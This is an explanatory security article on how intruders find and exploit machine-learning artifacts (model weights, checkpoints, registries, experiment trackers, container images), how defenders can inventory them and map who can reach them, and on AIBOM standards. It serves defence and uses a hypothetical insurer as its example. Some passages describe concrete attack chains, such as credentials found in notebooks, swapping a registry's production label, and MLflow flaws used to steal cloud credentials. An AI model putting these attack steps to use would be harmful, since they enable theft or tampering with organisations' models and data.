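# Machine-learning artifacts on compromised systems: what intruders can find, what they do with it, and how to protect it

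## What machine-learning artifacts are and why intruders look for them

Machine-learning artifacts are the things an organisation produces or uses when it builds and runs a machine-learning model: the trained model, the data it learned from, code, configuration files, logs, and the packaged software that deploys the model. Some take months and a lot of money to make. Others contain customers' data or control what a live product does. Someone who breaks into the organisation's network may therefore look for them. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this search as a separate technique, "Discover AI Artifacts".

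A data scientist's laptop can be useful to an intruder even if it holds nothing worth stealing. For example, a settings file in a project folder may contain the address of the company's model registry, the service that records its trained models, and a login saved on the laptop may still work there. After a few minutes of reading, the intruder knows which models the company has, what each one does and which one customers currently use. The company is worse off even before the intruder copies or damages anything, because the intruder no longer has to guess what to do next.

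### From raw data to a running model

Suppose the company is an insurer, and the model estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. The company starts with years of photographs and the matching repair bills. People, often at an outside labelling firm, mark the damage in each picture. Software then cleans and sorts the pictures and keeps track of versions. The stores and pipelines used for this work make up the data-management system. It also holds the test data, which are pictures that engineers keep back to measure the model on cases it has not seen.

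Engineers usually build a model like this by downloading an existing image model from a model zoo, a collection of ready-trained models, and training it further on their own photographs. Hugging Face is the largest public zoo, and some companies keep internal ones. The further training happens on the training stack, which includes the notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), the training code, the scheduler that hands out jobs, and the processors and storage. Engineers normally keep the code in a software repository, which stores every past version as well as the current one.

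Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, the plan for combining those numbers, can run the model on their own machines without the insurer knowing. Security researchers call having both white-box access. A customer who uploads a photograph and gets back an estimate has only black-box access, which is limited to the model's answers.

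Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during or after training. They often include extra data that lets engineers resume from that point, and a long run can leave many of them. If the insurer wants a variant for motorcycles, it may train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the larger model. MITRE notes that GGUF, a common file format for language models, can hold not only weights but also the templates and built-in instructions that shape every request to the model.

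The engineers may train the model hundreds of times before they are satisfied. An experiment tracker logs each run's settings, results and output files. When a run comes out well, the team enters its model in the model registry. According to the documentation of MLflow, an open-source tool that includes a registry, each model has a name and numbered versions. Each version links back to the run or notebook that produced it, so a reader can trace the data and settings behind it. The team can add descriptions of the algorithm and the datasets, and tags that mark, for example, whether a version has passed its checks. The team can also give the version meant for production a movable label, such as "champion". Production systems can load whichever version carries the label, in which case moving the label changes the model that customers get.

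The tracker and the registry are often the same software. ZenML's documentation page *MLflow Model Registry* describes MLflow as a way to track experiments, manage models and deploy them, so a single login may give an intruder access to all three functions.

Next, engineers bundle the program that runs the model, along with everything it needs, into a container image, a package of software that starts the same way on any suitable machine. They send the image to a container registry, which stores such images, and the servers that answer customers fetch it from there. The image sometimes includes the weights, so a company can guard its model registry closely and still have complete copies of the same model in its container registry, perhaps under another team's rules. Once the model is in service, it also generates logs, which can include the photographs that customers sent and the estimates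 they received. Copies or descriptions of the insurer's model are now in half a dozen systems.

### The technique in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE gives Discover AI Artifacts the number AML.T0007. In release 2026.07 of the catalogue, the definition covers adversaries who look through "private sources" to find out which AI artifacts a system holds and to learn more about each one. It names five kinds of artifact:

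- the software stack used to train and deploy models
- the systems that manage training and testing data
- container registries
- software repositories
- model zoos

According to the definition, intruders can use what they learn to identify targets for further collection, exfiltration (getting data out of the network) or disruption, and to tailor and improve their attacks.

The list gives only examples, and it omits model registries and experiment trackers, which would be among the most informative things the intruder on the laptop could find. Elsewhere in the catalogue, MITRE names both as systems an intruder may move to, along with notebooks, training pipelines and vector databases (stores that let software search text or images by similarity). A checklist based on the definition would be incomplete without them.

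Some related kinds of search have their own entries. "Discover AI Model Ontology" covers querying a model or reading its documentation to work out what it can recognise. "Discover AI Agent Configuration" covers looking up the tools and knowledge sources of an AI agent, a program in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers.

MITRE's other catalogues add little on AML.T0007. Unlike many techniques in the AI catalogue, it has no counterpart in MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue of intrusions in general. Its page in MITRE D3FEND, the catalogue of defences, is titled *Discover AI Artifacts* and has the same definition but no links to specific digital objects. PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Artifacts*, a third-party copy of the AI catalogue's data, lists access control and encryption as mitigations.

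### What the grade "Demonstrated" means

Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence behind it (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack the defender has authorised as a test) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Discover AI Artifacts is graded Demonstrated, and AI Artifact Collection, in which an intruder gathers the models and data they have located, is graded Realized.

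The two grades more likely differ because of how MITRE files its cases than because real intruders have gathered up models without ever looking for one. MITRE assigns each step of a case to one technique, and steps that involve searching often go under a technique for something else. In one red-team exercise, the team found its target's model file and training data, and MITRE files that step under collection. In another case, a security researcher registered an account through a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, and got into its private code repository. Credentials in the repository opened cloud storage that held unreleased apps and raw video. MITRE's description of this step uses the word "discovery", but MITRE places it in the collection stage.

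Criminals have also used a similar technique. In a campaign that MITRE records as LLM Jacking, people with stolen cloud credentials first covertly identified which language models the victims' accounts could use, then built a service to give other criminals access. The match is loose because the models belonged to cloud providers and were hosted on the providers' systems.

None of this shows that such searches are common. An intruder may not need to search, because the first machine they reach may already hold the artifacts. That seems to have happened in ShadowRay, a real campaign against internet-exposed installations of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. The machines that attackers could reach were running the victims' production workloads. The evidence for the Demonstrated grade is also modest. MITRE lists two exercises under the technique, a survey of exposed container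 registries and an impersonation of companies on Hugging Face. For the impersonation, it says only that the researcher "could have searched" for models inside the victim's environment.

So the grade describes MITRE's own case records and is a poor measure of how often intruders search. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that sorts techniques by grade so that defenders can set priorities. A defender who filtered for Realized techniques alone would see artifact gathering but miss the search that usually has to come before it. The catalogue now has monthly releases, and a single well-documented incident could change the grade.

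### Where the search falls in an intrusion

MITRE ATT&CK describes discovery as the stage in which adversaries learn about the system and the internal network before deciding how to act. The AI catalogue has the same stage. In a simplified intrusion, the intruder gets in (initial access), learns about the environment (discovery), and moves from the first machine to others (lateral movement). The intruder then gathers what they want (collection), transfers it out of the network (exfiltration), and causes damage, such as altering or destroying data (impact).

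Real intrusions often repeat some of these stages. The insurer's intruder finds the registry's address on the laptop, finds a link to the training run in the registry, follows it to the tracker, and learns there where the photographs are. Stolen logins make much of this possible. MITRE notes that compromised credentials may give access to more artifacts and so allow more discovery. MITRE added lateral movement to its AI catalogue only in October 2025.

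During discovery, the intruder is already inside, but the models and data may still be safe. Defenders can easily miss this stage because intruders often explore with tools that come with the operating system, according to MITRE ATT&CK, and because browsing a model registry is normal for a data scientist.

Much of what an intruder wants to know may be available without a break-in. A separate technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), covers searches of public sources such as open code repositories, public cloud storage and the victim's own websites. MITRE grades it Realized and treats it as preparation, part of the stage in which adversaries gather resources for an attack. Adversaries are particularly interested in public artifacts connected with the victim, since these may match what the victim runs in production. The insurer can decide what it publishes, but it has little control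 over a file once others have downloaded it. With private artifacts, it can still limit who reaches them and record who does. A private store that someone has misconfigured and left open to the internet falls between the two, because a stranger can read it without breaking in. MITRE nonetheless files its survey of exposed container registries under the private search.

At the other end, in AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035), the intruder gathers models and datasets to take away or to use in preparing an attack. MITRE includes the data that people generate when they interact with a model, so the insurer's logs of customer photographs count. An intruder who discovers a model on a registry page can begin collecting it by clicking the download link on the same page. The distinction is still useful to investigators, because a company has a much smaller problem if its logs show that an intruder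 read a list of models than if they show that the weights left the network.

### What the intruder can do with the knowledge

The simplest thing an intruder can do with these artifacts is steal them, which requires only read access. A trained model or private dataset may be worth a lot to a competitor, and intruders also steal them to prepare later operations.

If a stolen login also has write permission, the intruder can tamper with the artifacts. Shared stores attract tampering because, as MITRE D3FEND's *AI Artifacts* points out, many systems may pull the same model or dataset, so one malicious file can affect all of them. At the insurer, an intruder could change every estimate customers receive without altering a file, by moving the "champion" label to an older or weaker version. The servers would keep running normally. A cruder attack would be to delete the training data or the checkpoints.

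The intruder can also use what they found to attack the model from outside, without altering the insurer's systems. Suppose a fraudster wants to doctor photographs so that the model overestimates the damage. They could use trial and error against the public service, but MITRE notes that such black-box attacks are generally less effective, take more queries and may pass through an interface that the victim is monitoring. With a copy of the model, the fraudster can test the photographs offline. Similarly, the red team that found its target's model file took the model and training data out of the network, built deceptive inputs offline, checked them against the live system and then used them successfully. Even learning only which public model the insurer started from helps an intruder, who can use it in place of the real one while preparing the attack.

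## Taking inventory of what an intruder could find

The insurer can restrict or delete only the copies of its model that it knows about, and a single forgotten copy may be enough for an intruder. A useful inventory therefore covers abandoned files as well as the systems staff use every day. For each item, it lists the location, the size, the owner, and the people and programs that can read or change it.

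Suppose the insurer has a claims assistant as well as the model that estimates repair costs. The assistant is a language model that drafts letters and answers staff questions about past claims. Engineers downloaded an openly available model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and trained an adapter for it on the company's letters.

### Where to look, and in what order

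The search starts with cloud accounts, because the provider's invoices list accounts that engineers may have forgotten. In each account, the defender lists the storage buckets (top-level containers for files), the disks attached to training machines and the saved copies of those disks. The defender also lists the files in each bucket, since old checkpoints may have piled up there. Training software saves checkpoints automatically, and engineers have little reason to remove them once a run is over. If versioning is on, the bucket keeps the earlier version of a deleted file but leaves it out of an ordinary listing.

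Machine-learning platforms also create their own storage, which is easy to leave off the inventory because staff may never have chosen to create it. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson mention earlier work by Nitesh Surana of Trend Micro, who found credentials logged in plain text in file shares and storage belonging to Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform. For the same platform, they pass on advice to keep an inventory of models, workspaces, pipelines, datasets, endpoints (the addresses where models answer requests) and third-party dependencies.

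The model registry and the experiment tracker come next. Hawkins, who tests clients' defences for IBM, points out in *Becoming the trainer* that the storage behind the registry holds output from every run, including weights. It therefore also holds versions that aren't in the registry's list, so exporting that list doesn't give a complete inventory of models. A registry entry and the files it points to can also have different permissions, so each needs its own line in the inventory. Hawkins found that read-only rights to both Amazon's machine-learning service and its file storage were enough to list the registered models and download them.

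The inventory should also include vector databases. The claims assistant uses one to find relevant passages in the claims manual and in old letters. These databases commonly store the original text next to the numbers used for searching. If this one does, the insurer has a second copy of its claims correspondence, probably with different access rules from the first. Its owners may miss this if they think of the database as a search index.

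Code repositories are usually too small for large weights, but they hold configuration files, sample data, notebooks and sometimes a small model. Deleted files remain in the repository's history. Add-ons for large files store them on a separate server, which an inventory of the repository can miss. For AI agents, the repository may also contain system prompts (a model's standing instructions), lists of tools and deployment settings. MITRE warns that agent configuration files can include credentials for outside services.

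To find model weights in container images, the defender has to check every layer, in old versions of the image as well as the current one. Each layer records a set of changes to files. If one build step copies in the weights and a later step deletes them, they don't appear in the running container, but the earlier layer still contains them. A scanner that inspects only the final set of files will miss them.

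Ordinary work leaves data and other artifacts in notebooks and on workstations. If a data scientist displays twenty rows of customer claims in a notebook, those rows remain in every copy of it, even after the company restricts the original table. Notebooks can also contain credentials and the addresses of tracking servers, Hawkins notes, and rented training machines can hold credentials, training code and even training data. Inventories also commonly omit download caches. Many programs that download a model from a model zoo keep a copy to speed up later runs, in a hidden folder in the user's home directory that the user may never have opened.

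The last step is to find out what exists outside the company's day-to-day systems. Backups, which a different team often controls, may preserve models and customer data that the live systems no longer hold. Suppliers such as the labelling firm, a hosted experiment tracker or a consultant who trained an early version may also keep copies. The defender can't scan suppliers' systems, and has to rely on contracts, records of past transfers and direct questions, such as asking the labelling firm what happened to the photographs from jobs that finished two years ago.

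### Recognising what turns up

File extensions are a good first clue. MITRE lists .onnx, .h5, .pkl, .pth, .pb and .tflite as common extensions for model files. A search should also include .pt, .bin, .ckpt, .gguf and .safetensors, which is now a standard format for publishing weights. Some older formats can run code when loaded, so a scanner should read these files without loading them.

People rename files, so it helps to check the contents too. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF". A safetensors file starts with a readable list of its arrays of numbers, giving the name, shape and precision of each. Large models are usually split into files of a few gigabytes each, with a small index file that lists them, so a search for single files above 100 GB could miss a 140 GB model.

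| Kind of artifact | Usual places | How to recognise it | What a name or description can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Registry storage, images, caches | Model file endings, arrays of numbers | Task, size, product that uses it |
| Checkpoints | Training disks, storage buckets | Step numbers in folder names, optimizer files | When training ran and how far it got |
| Adapters | Registry storage, laptops | Small weights file with a settings file beside it | Base model and special purpose |
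| Datasets | Data stores, labelling firms | Tables, image folders, label files | Whose data it is, subject and period |
| Code and settings | Repositories, training machines | Python, YAML and JSON files | Architecture, data locations, connected tools |
| Run records | Experiment tracker | Run names, scores, links to files | Which ideas worked and where the results are |
| Container images | Container registry, servers | Tags and layer lists | Product, version and software in use |
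| Vector databases | Database servers | Collections of text with long lists of numbers | Which documents an assistant searches |
| Logs | Storage buckets, monitoring tools | Times, requests and answers | Who uses a model and for what |

An intruder can learn a lot without opening a file. A folder called "claims-letters-adapter-70b-v3" shows that the insurer has adapted a 70-billion-parameter language model to write letters, and that it has probably tried at least three versions. Configuration files reveal more. MITRE notes that they can list the kinds of object a model recognises, which helps an attacker work out how the victim uses the model. The repair-cost model's configuration file could list damage types, and a fraudster could then see which types the model has no category for.

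### Working out the sizes

The size of a model file follows from two numbers, the parameter count and the bytes that each parameter takes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, the assistant's base model comes to

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

Someone who sees 140 GB of weights in a listing can also work backwards and guess that the model has about 70 billion parameters. The guess is uncertain because engineers often compress models. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes about 35 GB.

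A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger. Under a common arrangement it takes about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the training method uses to decide the next adjustment. For the same model this gives

70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB.

Only a seventh of that is the 16-bit weights. An intruder who just wanted to run the model could ignore the other 840 GB.

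Adapters are at the other extreme. The most common kind, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to some of the model's matrices (rectangular grids of weights). It builds each correction by multiplying two thin matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction. Suppose the insurer's adapter has rank 16 and corrects four matrices, each 8,192 by 8,192, in each of the model's 80 layers. For one matrix, the two thin ones measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192:

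2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters.

The full matrix has about 67 million. For the whole adapter:

262,144 × 4 matrices × 80 layers = 83,886,080 parameters.

At two bytes each, 84 million parameters take 168 MB. In many models of this size, some of these matrices are narrower, which would make the adapter smaller.

The adapter is only 168 MB, less than an eight-hundredth the size of the base model, but it contains most of what the insurer added through its own training. Anyone can download the base model, so a person who has the adapter and knows which base model it fits can combine the two and run the insurer's version. An inventory that ignored files under 1 GB would omit the most distinctive part of the claims assistant.

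This holds because the engineers trained only an adapter. If they had changed all 70 billion parameters, the whole 140 GB would be proprietary. The insurer once tried that and abandoned the run, but three checkpoints are still in storage.

### The insurer's inventory

The table below shows the insurer's inventory after a full search. The company and its figures are invented, but the entries use the arithmetic above. The repair-cost model has 300 million parameters at four bytes each, so one version takes 1.2 GB and forty versions take 48 GB.

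Every line of the inventory needs an owner. In *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), data engineers manage data pipelines, and MLOps engineers, who run machine-learning systems in production, oversee machine-learning assets. The insurer divides the work in roughly the same way and puts DevOps engineers, who run its software builds and servers, in charge of container images.

| Artifact | Place | Size | Owner | Can read | Can write |
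|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair-cost model, 40 versions | Cloud storage, listed in model registry | 48 GB | MLOps engineers | Data scientists, estimate service | MLOps engineers, training pipeline |
| Claims-assistant adapter | Cloud storage, listed in model registry | 168 MB | MLOps engineers | Data scientists, assistant service | MLOps engineers, training pipeline |
| Assistant's base model | Cloud storage | 140 GB | MLOps engineers | All engineers, assistant service | MLOps engineers |
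| Three checkpoints from abandoned run | Cloud storage, old research folder | 2.94 TB | Nobody | Anyone with the shared research login | Anyone with the shared research login |
| Claim photographs, repair bills and test set | Cloud storage | 12 TB | Data engineers | Data scientists, training pipeline | Data engineers |
| Logs of customers' photographs and estimates | Cloud storage | 1.5 TB | Claims department | Data scientists, support staff | Estimate service |
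| Training-run records | Experiment tracker | 30 GB | Data scientists | All engineers | Data scientists, training pipeline |
| Training code, prompts and settings | Code repository | 2 GB | Data scientists | All engineers | Data scientists, MLOps engineers |
| Estimate-service image, with repair-cost model inside | Container registry | 6 GB | DevOps engineers | All engineers, production servers | DevOps engineers, build system |
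| Claims manual and past letters | Vector database | 25 GB | Claims department | Assistant service, anyone on the office network | Data engineers |
| Notebooks and downloaded models | Twelve laptops, one notebook server | 2 TB | Each data scientist | The user, IT administrators | The user, IT administrators |
| Backup of registry files, tracker and repository | Separate backup account | 80 GB | IT administrators | IT administrators | Backup service, IT administrators |
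| Photographs sent out for labelling | Labelling firm | 900 GB | Data engineers | Firm's staff | Firm's staff |

Some of the problems are obvious. The registry gives only data scientists, MLOps engineers and two automated systems access to the repair-cost model, but every engineer can download the container image that contains the same model. The vector database is open to the whole office. Nobody owns the checkpoints, so nobody is likely to delete them or notice if someone reads them.

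The last two columns record only what each system's own settings allow, so they miss indirect routes, such as an engineer's login saved on a support worker's laptop. The finished inventory should itself be listed, and few people should be able to read it, because an intruder who found it could skip most of the search.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

Software companies already have a standard kind of inventory, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which products use that component. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets. According to Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), ordinary SBOM standards can't adequately describe datasets, trained models or fine-tuned checkpoints. Their paper, *Building an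 Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describes how a group of volunteers extended one of these standards.

They extended SPDX, a standard from a Linux Foundation project. Its version 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile for data. The group considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36. It made only five compulsory for models and six for datasets, because its members preferred a short list that companies would fill in. A minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group describes a model that classifies the sentiment of text. It gives the model's name, version, download location and field of use, along with one training setting, a test score and an estimate of energy use.

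The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1, released for testing in January 2026, updates both profiles and adds new ones for hardware, services, safety, operations and supply chains. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), plans for the second candidate include security for AI agents and links to MITRE's catalogues.

The other main format is CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 an international standard in December 2025. A CycloneDX model record can include the model's task, architecture, training datasets, performance, known limitations and ancestors (the models it derives from). In an example from CycloneDX, the record for a text-to-speech model lists its base model as an ancestor and links to a separate record for its training data, which gives the data's address and classifies it as public.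 A similar record for the claims assistant would link the adapter to its base model and to the letters used to train it. If someone stole the adapter, the insurer could then see whose letters went into it.

Both formats describe a model and its origins, but they leave a large gap in an inventory of what an intruder could find. The fields in these examples include a download location, but they don't cover the copy on a laptop, the forgotten checkpoints or the staff who can read each file. Formal compliance doesn't help much either. According to SPDX's *AI*, the reference page for the AI profile, the two conformance rules specific to the profile both concern licences.

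The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries first set out the idea of a software bill of materials for AI in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) listed fifty minimum elements in seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the whole AI system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. None of this guidance is mandatory, and the French agency ANSSI expects it to change as the technology develops, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

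Several of the fifty elements would help the insurer:

- a hash of each model's weights or files, which is a short fingerprint computed from the contents
- the model's lineage, including the earlier model that engineers fine-tuned
- the origin of each dataset, including how people labelled it
- the sensitivity of each dataset, for example whether it contains personal data
- a description of how data moves between the parts of the system and to outside services

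The insurer can use the hash of its production model to search laptops and servers for matching files. This finds only exact copies, since converting or compressing a model changes the hash. The G7 list also has an element for security controls, which may include access controls, but none for who can read or modify each copy. The working group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough to improve security and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

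In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and seventeen partner bodies updated the minimum that any software's bill of materials should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers AI software but adds no elements for it, and refers readers to the G7 list. It allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. Weights and training data could fall under that exception, so a company could meet the minimum without listing its models. Other parts of the guidance suit AI well. CISA asks for a new SBOM with each software version, and asks the SBOM's author to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. The American standards agency NIST has also drafted templates for documenting models and datasets.

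The best large-scale evidence on how well these records work in practice comes from public models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The basic structure was always complete, but meaningful descriptions and information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often thin or missing. The tool could only organise what publishers had written, and a company's private models may be better or worse documented.

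The OWASP tool needs a model's name before it can start, so it can't find a checkpoint that nobody at the insurer remembers. AIBOMs are a good way to describe artifacts once a search has found them, and to keep those descriptions current. Erfan and colleagues also mention AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AIBOM during training, with hashes and details of the data. This saves someone from reconstructing the record later, but it doesn't cover copies that people make afterwards.

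### How to tell that something is missing

The easiest check is to compare the inventory with the storage bill. Before the insurer found its old checkpoints, the cloud-storage lines in its inventory came to about 13.7 TB, but the provider was charging for 16.6 TB. The 2.9 TB gap matched three checkpoints of 980 GB each. This check won't reveal a missing adapter or other small file, because the totals are rounded to more than its size.

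Small omissions are easier to find by looking for broken links between artifacts and records. An adapter needs a base model and a model needs training data, so if either is missing from the inventory, the search isn't finished. It is also unfinished if the scheduler's records show a training run with no output files on the list, or if a production server holds a model whose hash matches nothing in the registry. CISA suggests a similar check for SBOMs, using tools that analyse finished software to detect components the SBOM leaves out.

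Comparing two searches also gives an estimate of how many artifacts both missed. Suppose an automated scan finds 120 artifacts and interviews with the teams turn up 80, 60 of which the scan also found. Together the two searches found 140. The scan found three quarters of the artifacts that the teams mentioned. If it also found three quarters of all artifacts, the total is about 120 ÷ 0.75 = 160, and about 20 are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but here they probably aren't, because some artifacts, such as those in a former employee's cloud account, are likely to be missed by both. The true total is therefore probably higher than 160.

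A defender can also test the scan by asking a colleague to leave harmless model files in places it might miss, such as a download cache, a deleted image layer and a renamed folder. If the scan misses the file in the image layer, it has probably missed real ones there too.

A reviewer should be suspicious of an inventory with no entries marked "unknown". A company that has run experiments for years will have some files with no clear owner and some suppliers that haven't answered, so someone may have filled the gaps with guesses or left out the difficult items.

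## Tracing who can reach the artifacts, from the internet and from inside

The insurer's inventory misses indirect routes, in which a login saved in one system opens a second, and a login saved there opens a third. The insurer needs a map of how its systems connect to find these routes before an intruder does.

### Drawing a reachability map

A reachability map is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are the systems in the inventory, the accounts that people and programs use, and the places where an intruder might start, such as the internet or the office network. An arrow from one node to another means that somebody who controls the first can get into the second.

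Many arrows come from permissions, which the defender can read from each system's settings. Others come from credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) left in files. These are harder to trace because nobody keeps a list of them. Scanning tools can search notebooks, code and shared folders for text that matches a known key format, but they can miss an ordinary password, which may look like any other word. The defender also has to ask engineers which systems automatically run what they fetch from elsewhere. The insurer's training pipeline takes its code from the code repository, so anyone who can change that code can control the pipeline without a login for it.

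To use the map, the defender picks a starting point, marks every node its arrows lead to, and repeats this from each newly marked node until no new ones appear. Suppose the insurer runs its experiment tracker and model registry on one MLflow server, and a data scientist has left the server's login in a notebook saved to a shared folder. An intruder already on the office network opens the notebook and finds the login.

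| Step | Link the intruder follows | What it opens | Inventory lines so far | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLflow login in the notebook | Run records, 40 versions of the repair-cost model, claims-assistant adapter | 3 | 78 GB |
| 2 | Shared research login, pasted into the settings of an old run | Three abandoned checkpoints | 4 | 3.02 TB |
| 3 | A data scientist's repository token, in a script beside the checkpoints | Training code, prompts and settings | 5 | 3.02 TB |
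| 4 | Training pipeline, which runs code from the repository | Claim photographs, repair bills and test set | 6 | 15.02 TB |
| 5 | Container-registry password, in a settings file in the repository | Estimate-service image | 7 | 15.03 TB |

An intruder can use the login in the notebook to reach seven of the inventory's thirteen lines, which hold about 15 TB of data. If the insurer had checked only what that account may do on the MLflow server, it would have counted three lines and 78 GB. The intruder can also read the vector database without the notebook, because the database is open to the whole office. The remaining five lines are the logs of customers' photographs, the other notebooks and laptops, the backup, the labelling firm's copies and the assistant's base model.

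Deleting the research login from the run's settings and changing its password, since someone may have copied it, would help most. Steps 3 to 5 all depend on the old research folder, so this repair would leave the intruder with three lines on the map. Deleting the container-registry password would block access only to the image, and the intruder already has the model inside it from step 1.

A map like this misses routes that rely on stored credentials the search didn't find. It also goes out of date as soon as somebody pastes a password into a new notebook. An arrow shows that a route exists but gives little indication of how likely an intruder is to notice it.

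### Routes that IBM's testers have used

Hawkins and colleagues have followed similar chains while testing the defences of IBM's clients. One began with a phishing email. The testers gained wider rights in the company's directory of users and computers, then moved to a data scientist's workstation, where they found a login for Azure Machine Learning. They used it to open a notebook that was set up to send its results to an MLflow server and contained the server's password in plain text. They then listed the models registered on the server and downloaded one.

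Another chain began with a code repository token left on a file share. The testers used it to alter a project file, which the training environment then fetched and ran, as in step 4 of the example. This gave them control of a training machine in Amazon's cloud. Such machines often keep credentials in environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. According to Hawkins, the credentials frequently include logins for other parts of the training stack, such as the tracking server, or for the company's central data stores.

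Intruders therefore tend to pass through notebooks and training machines, so a defender should look first at the arrows leading out of them. The intruder's target is more often artifact storage or the model registry. The registry shows which models performed best, and so which of the many files in storage are worth taking.

Hawkins also gives the minimum permissions for three attacks on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform. Copying a model required the least access, since the testers needed only read access to SageMaker and to Amazon's file storage. To replace a model with an altered one, they also needed write access to the storage. To take over a notebook machine through its start-up settings, they needed full administrative rights over SageMaker.

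Companies tend to give read-only access freely to auditors, contractors and reporting tools because they can't break anything with it. The two permissions also look harmless separately, since one provides the list of models and their locations and the other provides the files. A reviewer who checks one service at a time could approve both for the same account without noticing that together they let someone take every registered model. The combination is easier to see on the map, where both arrows start at the same account.

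The earlier study by Hawkins and Thompson found much the same on three platforms. In the Azure Machine Learning example, the attacker starts by phishing a data scientist, who approves a login on the attacker's device. On BigML, a key from a public code repository gave access to a company's private datasets. On Google's Vertex AI, access tokens from an engineer's workstation gave access to whatever models that engineer could use. In each case the platform correctly accepted a valid login. The weak point was the place where the attacker got the login, and Hawkins and Thompson name file shares, intranet pages and staff workstations as common places to find one. A map that covered only machine-learning systems would miss the start of most of these routes.

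These studies are good evidence that such routes work in real companies. They don't show how common the routes are, because neither gives the number of clients tested or the share of tests that failed, and IBM sells this kind of testing. The insurer can learn more about its own risk by searching its shared folders for passwords than by estimating an industry average.

### Why an experiment-tracking server is a junction

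Data scientists, notebooks, training jobs and sometimes managers all connect to the tracking server, which in turn connects to many other systems. According to CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)*, an MLflow server holds credentials for file storage and a database, and often for the computers that train and run models. Someone who takes control of the server, or tricks it into giving up its credentials, can reach whatever the server can, while a person who logs in the usual way gets only what their own account allows.

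In 2026, three flaws in MLflow gave outsiders or ordinary users more access than they should have had. Each has a number in CVE, the public list of known software flaws.

| Flaw | Who could use it | What it opened | Made public | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2734 | Any user with a login | A list of every registered model version | 21 May 2026 | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-2652 | Anyone who could connect, even with login switched on | Jobs and their results | 14 May 2026 | 3.10.0 (one database lists 3.11.0) |
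| CVE-2026-64849 | Anyone who could connect if login was off, otherwise users with a login | Internal services, including those that issue cloud credentials | 17 August 2026 | 3.15.0 |

The flaw in the list of models affected companies that had set separate permissions for each model. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026), MLflow didn't check those permissions when a user searched for model versions, so any account could see the names, descriptions, tags and storage addresses of every version. If the insurer had given a contractor an account for one small project, the contractor could have learned about the claims-assistant adapter and where its files were. The address removes much of the searching, but it doesn't give access to the files.

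CVE-2026-2652 was a gap in MLflow's login check. MLflow's newer features ran on different web software from its older ones, and the check covered only some of the newer features. According to *CVE-2026-2652 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), someone who hadn't logged in could submit jobs, read their results, cancel them and add false records to experiments. An administrator who switched on the login and saw a password prompt would reasonably have thought the server was protected. To find this kind of gap, a tester has to try each of the server's functions without logging in, not just the front page.

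NVD lists version 3.10.0 as the fix for the flaw, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) lists 3.11.0 as the first safe version. The description in GitLab's entry gives 3.10.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, version 3.10.0 also fixed a flaw that let users overwrite each other's artifacts.

The most serious of the three flaws was in the registry's notification feature, which can send a message to another system, for example when a model changes. MLflow checked each message's destination, but attackers could get around the check and make the server send requests to addresses inside the company's network. The server then showed them the replies. Cloud machines can usually reach an internal metadata service, which gives their programs temporary credentials. Outsiders can't contact that service directly, but the flaw let them send requests to it through the server. Arghire reports in *MLflow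 Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that the security firm WatchTowr saw attackers use the flaw to steal cloud credentials within hours of it getting a CVE number.

CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, two days after publication, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026). At that point the record covered every version before 3.15.0 and described the attack as needing no login. The text in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), revised in November, covers only versions from 3.3.0 up to 3.15.0 and lists valid credentials as a requirement if the server's login is on. But MLflow's default setup has no login for this feature, so an attacker needs no credentials under that setup.

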